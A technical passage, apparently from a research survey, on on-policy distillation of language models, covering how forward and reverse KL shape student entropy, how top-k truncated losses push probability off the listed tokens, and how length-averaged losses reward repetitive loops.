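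With few prefixes, the student nearly matched the teacher, including in entropy, under either divergence. As the task grew harder, forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL left it with less, unless there were too many prefixes or the teacher's probabilities were too spread out, in which case it also left the student with more. When the loss mixed the two divergences, entropy early in training fell smoothly as the weight on reverse KL increased, but by the end of training it dropped abruptly at some intermediate weight.

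For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact relation. At the optimum, multiplying all of the student's logits by a number slightly above or below one cannot reduce the loss. It follows that the average logit over all prefixes is the same whether the teacher's probabilities or the student's supply the weights. A log-probability is just a logit minus a constant for that prefix, so the student's average entropy must equal its average cross-entropy with the teacher. Writing the cross-entropy as the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL gives

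$$\bar H(p_S) = \bar H(p_T) + \overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)},$$

where the bars denote averages over prefixes. In the first two-prefix example, the forward KL is 0.30, which is exactly the difference between 1.04 and 0.74. The student's excess entropy is the part of the loss that it failed to remove.

The result holds even if the student is far from the teacher, as long as the student has reached a stationary point and its last layer can rescale the logits. Ordinary pretraining amounts to forward KL with the training text in place of the teacher, so the result also predicts that a pretrained model's average entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 32 billion parameters, and found close agreement on the data each model had last trained on. The result compares the student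 with its teacher, not with its own earlier state, so a student that starts with much more entropy than its teacher can still lose entropy under forward KL.

The same rescaling argument does not settle the sign for reverse KL. It only limits how much the student's log-probabilities can vary. What does hold at every prefix is

$$H(p_S) = H(p_T) + \Delta - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T),$$

where $\Delta$ is the surprisal of the student's tokens under the teacher minus the teacher's own entropy. The student has less entropy than the teacher whenever $\Delta$ is smaller than the reverse KL. If the student sticks to the teacher's favourite tokens, $\Delta$ is negative and the student's entropy is certain to be lower. For the collapsed student in the four-token example, the sum is 1.07 − 0.38 − 0.69 = 0.

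The formula also helps explain why the effect reverses when the teacher is very uncertain. If the teacher gives all tokens similar probabilities, the surprisal term barely depends on the student, so the entropy term dominates. Zucchet and Linderman show that as the teacher approaches a uniform distribution, forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two all lead to the same student, which has more entropy than the teacher. This limit is mostly theoretical. In their language model experiments, reverse KL never raised average entropy, though they expect it to do so at some individual prefixes.

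### Separating the divergence from the source of the text

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with student-written text, so either could cause low entropy. Zucchet and Linderman tested the two choices separately. They distilled Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a base model with 0.6 billion, using mathematics problems, full-vocabulary divergences, and text written by either the teacher or the student. They did twelve runs of 800 steps each.

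Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Training on student-written text gave slightly *higher* entropy than training on teacher-written text, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. Teacher size hardly mattered. Each setting had only one run, but the effect of the divergence had the same direction in all of them. Zucchet and Linderman also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher solutions, to make sure that the result did not depend on students writing different text. Reverse KL again lowered entropy and forward KL raised it.

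Lower entropy did not mean worse answers in Zucchet and Linderman's experiments. When they sampled at full randomness during training, the reverse-KL students slightly beat the base model and the forward-KL students did worse. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes any model choose more predictably, all twelve students scored between 43.00% and 46.27% on the MATH500 test, above the base model's 42.87%. Some of the apparent benefit of reverse KL may therefore come from making the student choose more predictably, as a lower temperature does.

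Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) had run a similar comparison in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, with the same student and the two larger teachers, and their student came much closer to collapse. They trained on either the first 128 tokens of each response or up to 4,096. With the longer limit, reverse KL drove entropy close to zero and often pushed responses towards the maximum length, but average accuracy was still 1.21 points higher than with forward KL. With 128 tokens, training was more stable and the advantage was 3.68 points. The source of the text again had much less effect on entropy than the direction of KL, so student-written text is probably not necessary for the near-collapse. A small student and reverse KL are not sufficient to cause it, since the 128-token runs had both.

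With 4,096 tokens, the reverse-KL students had a lower average Pass@k than the forward-KL students, despite being more accurate on single attempts. Zhao and colleagues then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, which relies on trying varied answers. One reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. Judged on average accuracy, the near-collapse during distillation alone would not meet the tests for objective gaming, because the students had got better at the task. It looks worse if distillation was meant to prepare a model for more training.

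Piskorz and colleagues found reverse KL less reliable even on single attempts. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, varying the divergence, the text source and the learning rate. Forward KL gave average accuracies of 71% to 73% in every setting. Reverse KL gave accuracies from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate. The lower of their two main learning rates was twenty times the one Zhao and colleagues used, which may explain much of the disagreement. Removing the cap on gradient size also hurt reverse KL badly but left forward KL effective, which is expected if only reverse KL can produce unlimited gradients.

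Their results also show that the source of the text can matter. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, they gradually varied the text from teacher-like to student-like. Forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, but at the lower learning rate, reverse KL did much better on student-like text than on teacher-like text. The divergence thus seems to mostly determine what happens to entropy, but the choice of text can still affect whether a reverse-KL run succeeds.

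### Whether reverse KL is really mode-seeking

The usual explanation for this predates language models and uses the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with several peaks, or modes. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over all the peaks, while minimizing reverse KL places it on one of them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) applies this explanation to distillation, describing forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking.

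Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argued that the bell-curve argument doesn't carry over to language models. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't match a teacher with several, whereas a language model's probabilities over its vocabulary can have any shape. Setting the logit gradients of either forward or reverse KL to zero for every token gives the same solution, a student equal to the teacher. In small simulations, students trained with each divergence matched the teacher within 200 rounds of training, whatever the shape of its probabilities. Wu and colleagues concluded that the divergences differ only before the student matches the teacher, with forward KL fitting the teacher's most probable tokens better early in training and reverse KL fitting the improbable ones better.

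The mathematics is correct, but it describes one prefix at a time. Wu and colleagues' simulated student could set every logit freely. A real student can produce any probabilities after one prefix, but not after all prefixes at once, because the same weights determine them all. Their simulations correspond to the case in Zucchet and Linderman's toy model with few prefixes, where the divergences do agree. Even a capable student can behave differently under the two divergences if training stops early, as Wu and colleagues expected in practice. A low average divergence does not rule this out. The gradients agree only when the student's and teacher's probabilities are close in relative terms for every token, and a student can be far off on rare tokens while its average divergence stays low.

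Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply to Wu and colleagues along these lines and offer a more specific mechanism. For any chosen token $m$, they split the reverse KL into two parts,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \| p_T) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_S \| \tilde p_T) + \big(1 - p_S(m)\big)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_S \| \hat p_T).$$

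Here $\tilde p$ contains two probabilities, one for token $m$ and one for all other tokens combined, and $\hat p$ contains the probabilities of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Because the second part is multiplied by $1 - p_S(m)$, the student can reduce it either by correcting the probabilities of the other tokens or simply by making $m$ more probable.

Suppose the four-token teacher stays the same, but the student's probabilities are (0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30). The student already matches the teacher on the first token, so forward KL leaves that token's logit alone. Reverse KL pushes it up by 0.42, only because of mistakes among the other three tokens. The first token will eventually return to 0.50 if the student can correct those mistakes, but otherwise the student will stay overconfident.

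Luong and colleagues measured overconfidence. Their reverse-KL student averaged a confidence of 0.91, above the teacher's, while the forward-KL student averaged 0.75. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in the output that are different from one another, was 0.600 under reverse KL and 0.755 under forward KL. The shortcut seems to account for only a little of this difference. When they altered the loss to remove it, Distinct-2 rose to 0.622, about a seventh of the way to the forward-KL figure. In another pair of models, the same change raised entropy by between 5% and 29%, depending on the test set.

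Luong and colleagues also report that reverse KL matches the improbable tokens poorly, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that it fits them first. The gradients explain both results, because reverse KL quickly lowers a token's probability when the student has set it too high but is slow to raise it when the student has set it too low. How well it fits the improbable tokens therefore depends on whether the student starts by giving them too much probability or too little.

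So the bell-curve picture gets the direction of the effect right for many real students, but it is unreliable on the details. Reverse KL may not move a student to the teacher's largest mode, for example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes the related point that when a model already has several modes, forward KL can pull probability away from an old mode to cover the target, while reverse KL can leave the old mode untouched.

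This difference is easy to see in an experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, who told the teacher to reason in Spanish and trained an English-writing student to imitate it. Three of the four combinations of divergence and text source produced a student that almost always wrote in Spanish. With the fourth, reverse KL on the student's own text, the student mostly kept writing in English. They suggest that once a response has begun in English, even a teacher with Spanish instructions gives English continuations a high probability, so the student can match it without changing language. If they are right, the same training could also leave a bad habit in place, as long as the teacher gives a high probability to continuing the habit once it has begun.

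## Losses computed on only the most probable tokens

The reverse KL in the previous section sums over the whole vocabulary, but many training runs sum over only a short list of probable tokens. The shortened sum is not always a divergence. In some versions, a student whose distribution is far from the teacher's can get a lower loss than one that matches the teacher exactly.

Keeping only the most probable tokens saves a lot of memory. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report that the full set of scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher takes 303,872 bytes per position of text, while the 256 most probable tokens take 1,536. Over a 30,000-token reasoning trace, that is about 9.1 gigabytes against 46 megabytes. Dropping the other tokens seems to lose little, because language models concentrate most of their probability on a few. *Entropy-Aware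 On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* used 16 tokens, which held most of the teacher's probability and took 144 MiB per batch. But improbable tokens can matter too. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work on tool use in which a list of the most probable tokens, holding 99.99% of the probability, omitted tokens that decided the outcome.

Either the teacher or the student can supply the list of most probable tokens. The teacher's list contains the tokens the student should learn to produce, and developers can store it once and reuse it, but it may omit a bad token that the student often produces. The student's list includes such tokens but may omit good ones to which the student assigns low probability, and it has to be recomputed as the student changes.

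For the remaining tokens, the options are again to drop them, renormalise the listed probabilities or pool everything else in one bucket.

### How dropping the rest moves probability off the list

Let $U$ be the list at one prefix, $Q$ the total probability that the teacher gives to the tokens on it, and $P$ the student's total. Dropping the other tokens from the reverse KL leaves

$$L_{\text{drop}} = \sum_{v \in U} p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

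Suppose the student has already learned the teacher's proportions on the list, so that $p_S(v) = (P/Q)\,p_T(v)$ for every listed token. All the logarithms then equal $\ln(P/Q)$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{drop}} = P\ln\frac{P}{Q}, \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{drop}}}{dP} = \ln\frac{P}{Q} + 1.$$

When the models agree, $P = Q$ and the loss is zero. But the slope with respect to $P$ is +1 there, so the student can lower the loss further by moving probability off the list. The loss reaches its minimum of $-Q/e$ at $P = Q/e$. With $Q$ close to 1, the student that minimizes the loss puts about 37% of its probability on the list and 63% elsewhere, for a loss of about −0.37.

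A real KL divergence can't be negative. In the full sum, the terms for the other tokens would grow and more than cancel the saving, but the truncated loss omits them. The loss is the same whichever unlisted tokens receive the 63%. The result doesn't depend on the assumption about proportions either. In *ResOPD*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) minimise each token's term separately and find that each is lowest when the student's probability is $p_T(v)/e$, so this is the minimum over all possible students.

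Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with this loss on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. Within 50 steps, the student put over 90% of its probability outside the list. Its entropy kept rising, and it scored 3.35% on MATH500. The optimal share outside the list is $1 - Q/e$, where $Q$ is the teacher's total probability on the list. This share is 63% when $Q$ is 1 and 90% when $Q$ is 0.27. The student probably passed 63% because $Q$ fell as the text got worse and the teacher's predictions spread beyond its top 16 tokens.

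*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a run with an unnormalised top-20 reverse KL that ended very differently. Training went well at first, then deteriorated around step 700 as rollouts grew longer and filled with "wait" and "but". By step 1000 the student produced "maybe" almost deterministically. The paper traces the problem to the +1 in the slope above, which also appears in the gradient for each token:

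$$\nabla L_{\text{drop}} = \sum_{v \in U} p_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} + 1\right]\nabla \ln p_S(v).$$

Over the full vocabulary, the +1 terms cancel because the probabilities always sum to one. When the loss covers only a list of the most probable tokens, these terms no longer cancel, and a token's term pushes its probability up only if the teacher gives it more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the student's probability. This explains the high-entropy student in Huang and Wei's run well, but it less easily explains a student that is nearly certain of "maybe".

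### The repetitive run in SWE-OPD

The same difficulty arises in *SWE-OPD*, by Yuhang He and colleagues, which applied on-policy distillation to coding agents. The student receives a description of a software problem, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a fix or runs out of steps. The resulting text can run to 128,000 tokens. The team compared the sampled-token loss with a top-k loss on the student's own 128 most probable tokens,

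$$L = \sum_{v \in U} \frac{p_S(v)}{Z}\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

Here $Z$ has the same value as $P$, but the software treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The loss is only partly normalised, because the division applies to the weights and not to the probabilities inside the logarithm. If the proportions match, its value is $\ln(P/Q)$, which has no lower limit as $P$ shrinks. The gradient is

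$$\nabla L = \sum_{v \in U} \frac{p_S(v)}{Z}\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\,\nabla \ln p_S(v) \;+\; \nabla \ln P.$$

The sum is zero when the two models agree on the listed tokens. The extra term, $\nabla \ln P$, does not depend on the teacher, and a training step against it lowers $P$, which is support escape. Because $Z$ is held constant, the outward push with matched proportions stops at $P = Q/e$, as it does for the plain truncated loss. The loss is then −1.

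An appendix demonstrates the effect with a vocabulary of 102 tokens, computing the loss on only two of them. The student gives these two probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, and the teacher gives them 0.60 and 0.30, so the student should move probability onto them. Instead, after 40 steps of training on the top-k loss, the student's total probability on the other 100 tokens rises from 20% to 45.6%. The loss improves from −0.117 to −0.502, while the full reverse KL worsens from 0.054 to 0.430. With the exact average gradient of the sampled-token loss, the probability on the other 100 tokens falls to 14.0% and the full reverse KL falls to 0.015.

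In the real runs, this loss helped one student but not the other. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues, after training on the team's internal data. The teachers were Qwen3.6-27B for the Qwen student and GLM-5.2 for the GLM student.

| Student and loss | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before distillation | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
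| Qwen3.5-9B, top-k loss | 61.6 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, sampled-token loss | 61.3 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before distillation | 59.9 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, top-k loss | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| GLM-4.5-Air, sampled-token loss | 60.4 | 37.1 | 45.0 |

The Qwen result also held on ScaleSWE, a public dataset, where training with the top-k loss raised the three test scores by 2.6, 3.5 and 2.8 points. Supervised training on the teacher's attempts, including the failed ones, lowered all three scores.

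GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, repeated itself severely when trained with the top-k loss. Its entropy first rose and then dropped, much as in the AOPD run, and repetition increased sharply during the drop. The loss decreased overall as repetition rose. When trained with the sampled-token loss, the model showed no repetition and no sharp final drop in entropy.

### Whether support escape caused the repetition

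SWE-OPD presents support escape as a possible but unproven cause of the collapse. The sampled-token loss trained the same student without trouble, which is good evidence that the top-k loss was at fault. On average, the sampled-token loss has the same gradient as the full reverse KL, including for tokens off the list. SWE-OPD also reports that GLM chose tokens to which its teacher gave much lower probability more often than Qwen did. It speculates that suppressing these tokens sent more of GLM's probability off the list, while Qwen agreed with its teacher closely enough to avoid this.

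The size of the push supports that account of Qwen. When the models agree, the upward pushes on all unlisted logits add up to the probability outside the list. Qwen's list of 128 tokens covered 99.97% of the teacher's probability late in training on ScaleSWE. If the student's coverage was similar, the total push was only about 0.0003 per position. Lists of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens brought no consistent improvement, which also suggests that little probability was leaking to unlisted tokens.

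But support escape explains the rise in GLM's entropy better than the later fall. The list contained the student's own most probable tokens, so a student that puts nearly all its probability on one next token has very little probability outside the list, and the loss pushes almost none outward. The loss value could help test whether this happened, since it can never be lower than $\ln P$ at any prefix. A repetitive student with $P$ near 1 must therefore have a loss near zero or above, and the loss can only get close to zero if the teacher also gives the repetition high probability. A loss well below zero would mean that probability was still outside the list.

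The team attributes the later stage to escape changing the student's actions, which changed the prefixes it trained on next, until the errors compounded. The team's worked example holds the prefix fixed and, as they acknowledge in the appendix, doesn't model the concentration on repetitive text. Measuring the effect in the real model would require updates at fixed test prefixes.

SWE-OPD also includes an offline version that could have helped separate these effects. It collects rollouts from the initial student once, stores the teacher's scores for them, and trains without generating new text. Qwen improved on all three tests under both losses, and the offline method used 59.4% fewer GPU-hours for Qwen and 72.6% fewer for GLM. For GLM, however, SWE-OPD reports offline results only with the sampled-token loss. Training GLM offline with the top-k loss would have shown whether the failure required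 new rollouts.

### Renormalising removes the reward for escape but does not undo it

If the software rescales both models' listed probabilities to sum to one, and differentiates through the rescaling, then $P$ and $Q$ cancel. A student that matches the teacher's proportions among the listed tokens has a loss of zero whatever $P$ is. The loss doesn't push probability off the list, but it doesn't bring it back either. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with four listed tokens in which the student's probability outside the list rises from 20% to 60%. The renormalised loss stays at zero while the full forward KL rises from zero to 0.335.

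They prove that if the list is fixed and short enough, the student's internal state at each prefix can move in directions that change $P$ but not the renormalised loss. To test whether real training drifts this way, they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, using only a loss on the teacher's top 256 tokens. After 500 steps, the student had 7.8% of its probability outside the list, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 2.2% for the teacher. Adding ordinary cross-entropy on the training text cut the gap between student and teacher to about a quarter. These runs used fixed text, and the effect there was smaller than the effect of choosing a different teacher and student.

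Training on student-written text seems to make the drift much worse. Huang and Wei tested the renormalised loss on three pairs of models, and the student's probability outside the teacher's top 16 tokens rose steadily in all of them. In the pair from their truncated-loss experiment, this probability reached about 60% and entropy reached about 6. Across checkpoints of such a run, MATH500 accuracy fell from above 70% to below 20% as the probability outside the top 16 grew.

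The proposed explanation for the growth in probability outside the list is that the updates to the listed logits sum to zero, but the tokens have different probabilities. Suppose the student gives two listed tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, leaving 0.2 outside the list, and the teacher ranks the two tokens in the opposite order. Lowering the first logit and raising the second by 0.1 each takes more probability from the first token than it adds to the second. After the softmax, the probability outside the list rises from 0.2 to 0.207. This happens whenever the student's errors are mostly on its most probable listed tokens, so a larger gap between student and teacher makes it more likely. In further tests, shorter lists and longer responses made the problem worse.

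In Huang and Wei's comparison, the drift stopped when the list held the student's most probable tokens instead of the teacher's, because any token that gains enough probability joins the list. But the student's responses grew to the limit of 7,168 tokens within 50 steps, while responses stayed at a reasonable length with the teacher's list. Average accuracy was 29.8% with the student's list and 30.2% with the teacher's.

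### Repairs to the truncated loss

The most direct repair holds the logarithm in the truncated loss constant during differentiation, which removes the +1. The resulting gradient is

$$\sum_{v \in U} p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\,\nabla \ln p_S(v).$$

*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* found that training with this stop-gradient version stayed stable. Yang and colleagues show that if the student's logits can vary freely, the gradient is zero only when every listed probability matches the teacher's. The loss still doesn't constrain how the student divides probability among the unlisted tokens.

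Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RP-OPSD*, use a bias-corrected loss taken from earlier work on multi-teacher distillation,

$$\sum_{v \in U}\left[p_S(v)\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - p_S(v) + p_T(v)\right].$$

Differentiating $-p_S(v)$ cancels the +1, so this loss has the same gradient as the stop-gradient version. Unlike that version, its value is never negative and reaches zero only when the listed probabilities match. Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B model to answer questions about shrunken images. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the model that saw the full-size images. The correction raised average accuracy on eight visual tests from 81.59% to 82.73%. The uncorrected model still performed fairly well after 55 steps, so the fault isn't necessarily catastrophic in a short run with a closely matched teacher.

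A tail bucket keeps the probability outside the list in the loss by adding

$$(1-P)\,\ln\frac{1-P}{1-Q}.$$

The list and the bucket together cover every outcome, so the result is a true KL divergence, but it does not depend on how probability is divided among the tokens in the bucket. The table compares these treatments for a teacher with $Q = 0.99$ and a student whose relative probabilities on the list match the teacher's. The student's total probability on the list either equals the teacher's or is $P = 0.364$, which minimizes the plain truncated loss.

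| Treatment | Loss | At P = 0.99 | At P = 0.364 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rest | $P\ln(P/Q)$ | 0 | −0.36 |
| Rescale the student's weights only | $\ln(P/Q)$ | 0 | −1.00 |
| Renormalise both models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the bias correction | $P\ln(P/Q) - P + Q$ | 0 | 0.26 |
| Add a tail bucket | $P\ln(P/Q) + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-Q}$ | 0 | 2.28 |

Huang and Wei tested the bucket against the renormalised loss on six mathematics tests. With the bucket, average accuracy rose from 33.4% to 38.7% for the Qwen2.5 student, from 10.6% to 18.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, and from 42.2% to 44.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The bucket also beat the sampled-token loss, by smaller margins of 1.5, 3.0 and 0.4 points. It needs no extra information from the teacher and added about 1% to total training time. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a bucket with the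 student's own list and also found that removing the bucket hurt performance, although the bucket contributed little to the value of the loss.

### Using the sampled token to correct the tail

Along with its list of most probable tokens, the teacher can return its probability for the sampled token, even if that token isn't on the list. The part of the gradient that the list leaves out can then be estimated. An earlier method computes the listed part exactly and adds the full sampled-token gradient whenever the student draws an unlisted token. This estimate is correct on average, but the corrections are rare and large. Even when the list covers 98.4% of the probability, Yang and colleagues count 460 to 470 corrections in a 30,000-token trace.

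ResOPD makes the corrections smaller by using the bucket to predict them. Its gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = g_{\text{bucket}} + J\,(G - \mu),$$

where $g_{\text{bucket}}$ is the gradient of the loss with a tail bucket, $J$ is 1 if the sampled token is off the list and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the sampled-token gradient, and $\mu$ is the bucket's prediction of $G$. Over the student's possible choices, the average of $\hat g$ is exactly the full reverse-KL gradient. In tests at fixed prefixes with the teacher's top four tokens, ResOPD reduced the variance of the gradient by 52% to 75% compared with the sampled-token loss.

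Yang and colleagues then distilled Qwen3.5-27B into a 4-billion-parameter student. One of the methods they compared came from *KL for a KL* (2026) and uses a top-k divergence as a baseline to reduce noise in the sampled-token update. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, both at the end of training and across checkpoints saved throughout the run.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Average over training (%) |
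|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 42.85 | – |
| Sampled token | 44.03 | 46.69 |
| Teacher's list, stop-gradient | 44.76 | 44.63 |
| Exact list, sampled tail | 45.72 | 46.18 |
| Tail bucket | 48.17 | 47.94 |
| Sampled token with top-k baseline | 48.85 | 47.49 |
| ResOPD | 50.12 | 47.96 |

ResOPD finished almost two points ahead of the tail bucket alone, but the two were level over the whole run, so much of ResOPD's final lead depends on when training stopped. In this comparison, the bucket seems to provide most of the benefit, while the stop-gradient repair is stable but provides much less.

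Lower variance didn't reliably lead to better answers either. Huang and Wei's sampled correction for the tail bucket also recovers the full gradient on average. At fixed prefixes, it had about half the variance of ResOPD, but it finished at 46.33% in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In Huang and Wei's tests, it improved on the plain bucket by 0.8 points for one pair of models and by 0.03 points for another.

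The main ResOPD runs excluded improbable tokens when the student generated its rollouts, so the guarantee about the average gradient did not hold for them. Without those filters, ResOPD still outperformed the exact-list method after one pass through the data, by 47.9% to 45.2%. At five times the default learning rate, its lead was 3.8 points. At ten times the default, both methods diverged within six steps.

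### Recovering the full vocabulary from less data

A full-vocabulary loss avoids the problem of unlisted tokens, and DeepSeek's approach of storing the output of the teacher's last internal layer makes it practical. For the Qwen3 teacher in Khanbayov and Kurban, this output takes 8,192 bytes per position, about a thirty-seventh of the space needed for the full set of scores. Rebuilding the scores requires extra computation and access to the teacher's output weights. Over 200 training steps, the loss computed from the stored output was identical to the loss computed from the live teacher.

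A longer list can in principle do the same, because every score is a fixed function of that layer. But the list needs at least one more token than the layer has numbers, or 4,097 tokens for this teacher. The lists that Khanbayov and Kurban found in published work were 14 to about 500 times too short for their teachers. When they compared methods at equal or smaller storage, the stored layer did better than a list of 1,024 tokens for three of five teachers.

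## How long and repetitive text improves the objective

A full-vocabulary loss covers every possible next token at a prefix, but training still averages that loss over text the student wrote. Suppose a rollout contains 1,000 tokens of reasoning, with an average reverse KL of 0.2, followed by 9,000 tokens of one repeated sentence, with an average of 0.0004. The average over the whole rollout is about 0.02. The repetition makes the reported loss about ten times lower without bringing the student closer to the teacher at any prefix.

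*Mismatch Matters* describes a rollout in which the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant" over and over, until the median KL was 0.0004 and the student and teacher always ranked the same token first. After enough repetitions the next token is easy to predict, so the two models agree and the teacher's correction vanishes.

The effect depends on averaging the loss over tokens. In the example, the loop raises the total KL from 200 to 203.6, because a divergence is never negative, so a loss that sums over tokens would rise slightly. Many losses instead divide by the rollout's length, including the representative objective in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

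### Early evidence from MiniLLM

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *MiniLLM*, described the problem in work first released in 2023. They trained students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, minimising reverse KL over whole responses. The exact gradient of that objective gives each token credit for every log-ratio from its own position onwards,

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \big[\log p_T(y_{t'}) - \log p_S(y_{t'})\big],$$

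so the choice of a token depends partly on how well the models agree on the text after it. Gu and colleagues found that their students, especially the small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that scored well with the teacher.

Their main safeguard was teacher-mixed sampling, in which both models help to write the training text. Each token comes from the mixture

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, p_T + (1-\alpha)\, p_S,$$

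with $\alpha = 0.2$, and a weight on each update corrects for the tokens not coming from the student alone. The exact weight is a product over all the tokens so far, which varies too much to be useful, so Gu and colleagues kept only the current token's factor.

Mixing is a fairly mild intervention because it can lower a token's probability by at most a fifth, however low the teacher's probability is. If the student gives 30% to a token that would start a repetition and the teacher gives it 1%, the mixture still gives it 24%. Once a loop is established, both models favour the same token, so mixing changes almost nothing.

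Gu and colleagues added the other relevant safeguard, length normalisation, because the students' answers were too short. Log-ratios are negative on average, so their sum tends to fall as a response gets longer, and the students drifted towards empty responses. Length normalisation divides the sum of the later log-ratios by the number of tokens left. This removed the penalty on length, but a long, predictable ending can improve the resulting average.

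### How loops spread when updates ignore later text

Most current implementations drop the later terms. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* explains the appeal of dropping them with a worst-case bound on the variance of the gradient. The bound grows with the fourth power of the rollout's length if the later terms are kept, and with the square if they are dropped. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the bound by sixteen with the later terms and by four without them.

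In a toy experiment from the same paper, a student network with about 4,000 parameters learned from two teachers to move a point along a line, towards a target on the left in one task and on the right in the other. With no credit for later steps, the student moved the point towards the target in both tasks. With full credit, the point often drifted in the wrong direction and settled away from the target.

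The update that uses less compute gives a token that starts a loop no credit for the easy text that follows, so it is less clear why loops would spread.

Training can reinforce repetition once the student has started repeating itself. Suppose a sentence has already appeared a few times, and at each token the student continues the repetition with probability 90% and the teacher with 99%. A sampled token that continues the loop has an advantage of +0.10, and one that leaves it has an average advantage of about −2.3. Both updates make the student more likely to continue. If the student reaches the teacher's 99%, the expected time before it leaves the loop grows from 10 tokens to 100.

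Distillation has worked as designed at each of these prefixes, because the student now matches the teacher more closely, but the teacher gives bad guidance after such a prefix. *Mismatch Matters* tested this by cutting off naturally looping rollouts 200 tokens after the repetition began and having the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases, meaning that at least 80% of the eight-token sequences it wrote were already in the last part of the student's text. The teacher always picked its most probable token in this test, and it might have escaped the loop more often with random sampling.

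The teacher can also reinforce the text that leads up to a loop. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* describes a student that kept reasoning after it had effectively reached an answer, then began repeating "wait", and later wrote malformed text in another language. The teacher still gave high probability to many of these tokens.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, give an analysis which suggests that the early repetitions matter most. For a sampled token with probability $p$ and advantage $A$, they show that a small update changes its probability, per unit of learning rate, by between

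$$|A|\,p(1-p)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2|A|\,p(1-p)^2.$$

If the student gives the next loop token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 80%, the lower bound is 0.059. If the student gives it 90% and the teacher 99%, the bound is about 0.0009, almost seventy times smaller. The student therefore learns to continue a loop mainly while it is still unsure whether to, and once the repetition is nearly certain, there is little left to learn in either direction.

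This explains why loops get longer better than it explains why they start more often. For more loops to start, the student's predictions must change at prefixes that contain no repetition yet, probably through the shared weights. Zhang and colleagues found that when an update included only one position, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its advantage. In real training, where each update includes many positions, it did so only about half the time. Thousands of updates that favour copying earlier text could plausibly make copying more likely elsewhere, though this experiment did not test loops.

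### A sudden jump in truncation and repetition

*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this kind of failure as it developed in three teacher–student pairs. The students were mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and both teachers had 7 billion. Luo and colleagues first trained the students on 33,000 written solutions, then used on-policy distillation on another 13,000 problems.

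The truncation rate and a repetition rate were both tracked. A rollout counted as repetitive if ordinary file compression shrank its last 10,000 characters by more than a factor of ten. This test catches exact or nearly exact loops but misses looser kinds of padding.

At first, accuracy rose and almost no rollouts were repetitive. Then, within about 30 training steps, the truncation rate (the share of rollouts cut off at the length limit) climbed almost to 100%, and the repetition rate jumped to between 30% and 60%. Both rates also jumped on the MATH500 test problems, where accuracy fell sharply. Truncation was already common in the early stable phase, affecting about half of the smaller student's rollouts and 23% of the larger one's. Many of the later truncated rollouts did not meet the test for repetition, so exact loops accounted for only part of the growth in length.

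Luo and colleagues split the update into contributions from ordinary text and from repetitive endings. Put in terms of averages, the split is

$$g = (1-\rho)\,g_{\text{other}} + \rho\,g_{\text{loop}},$$

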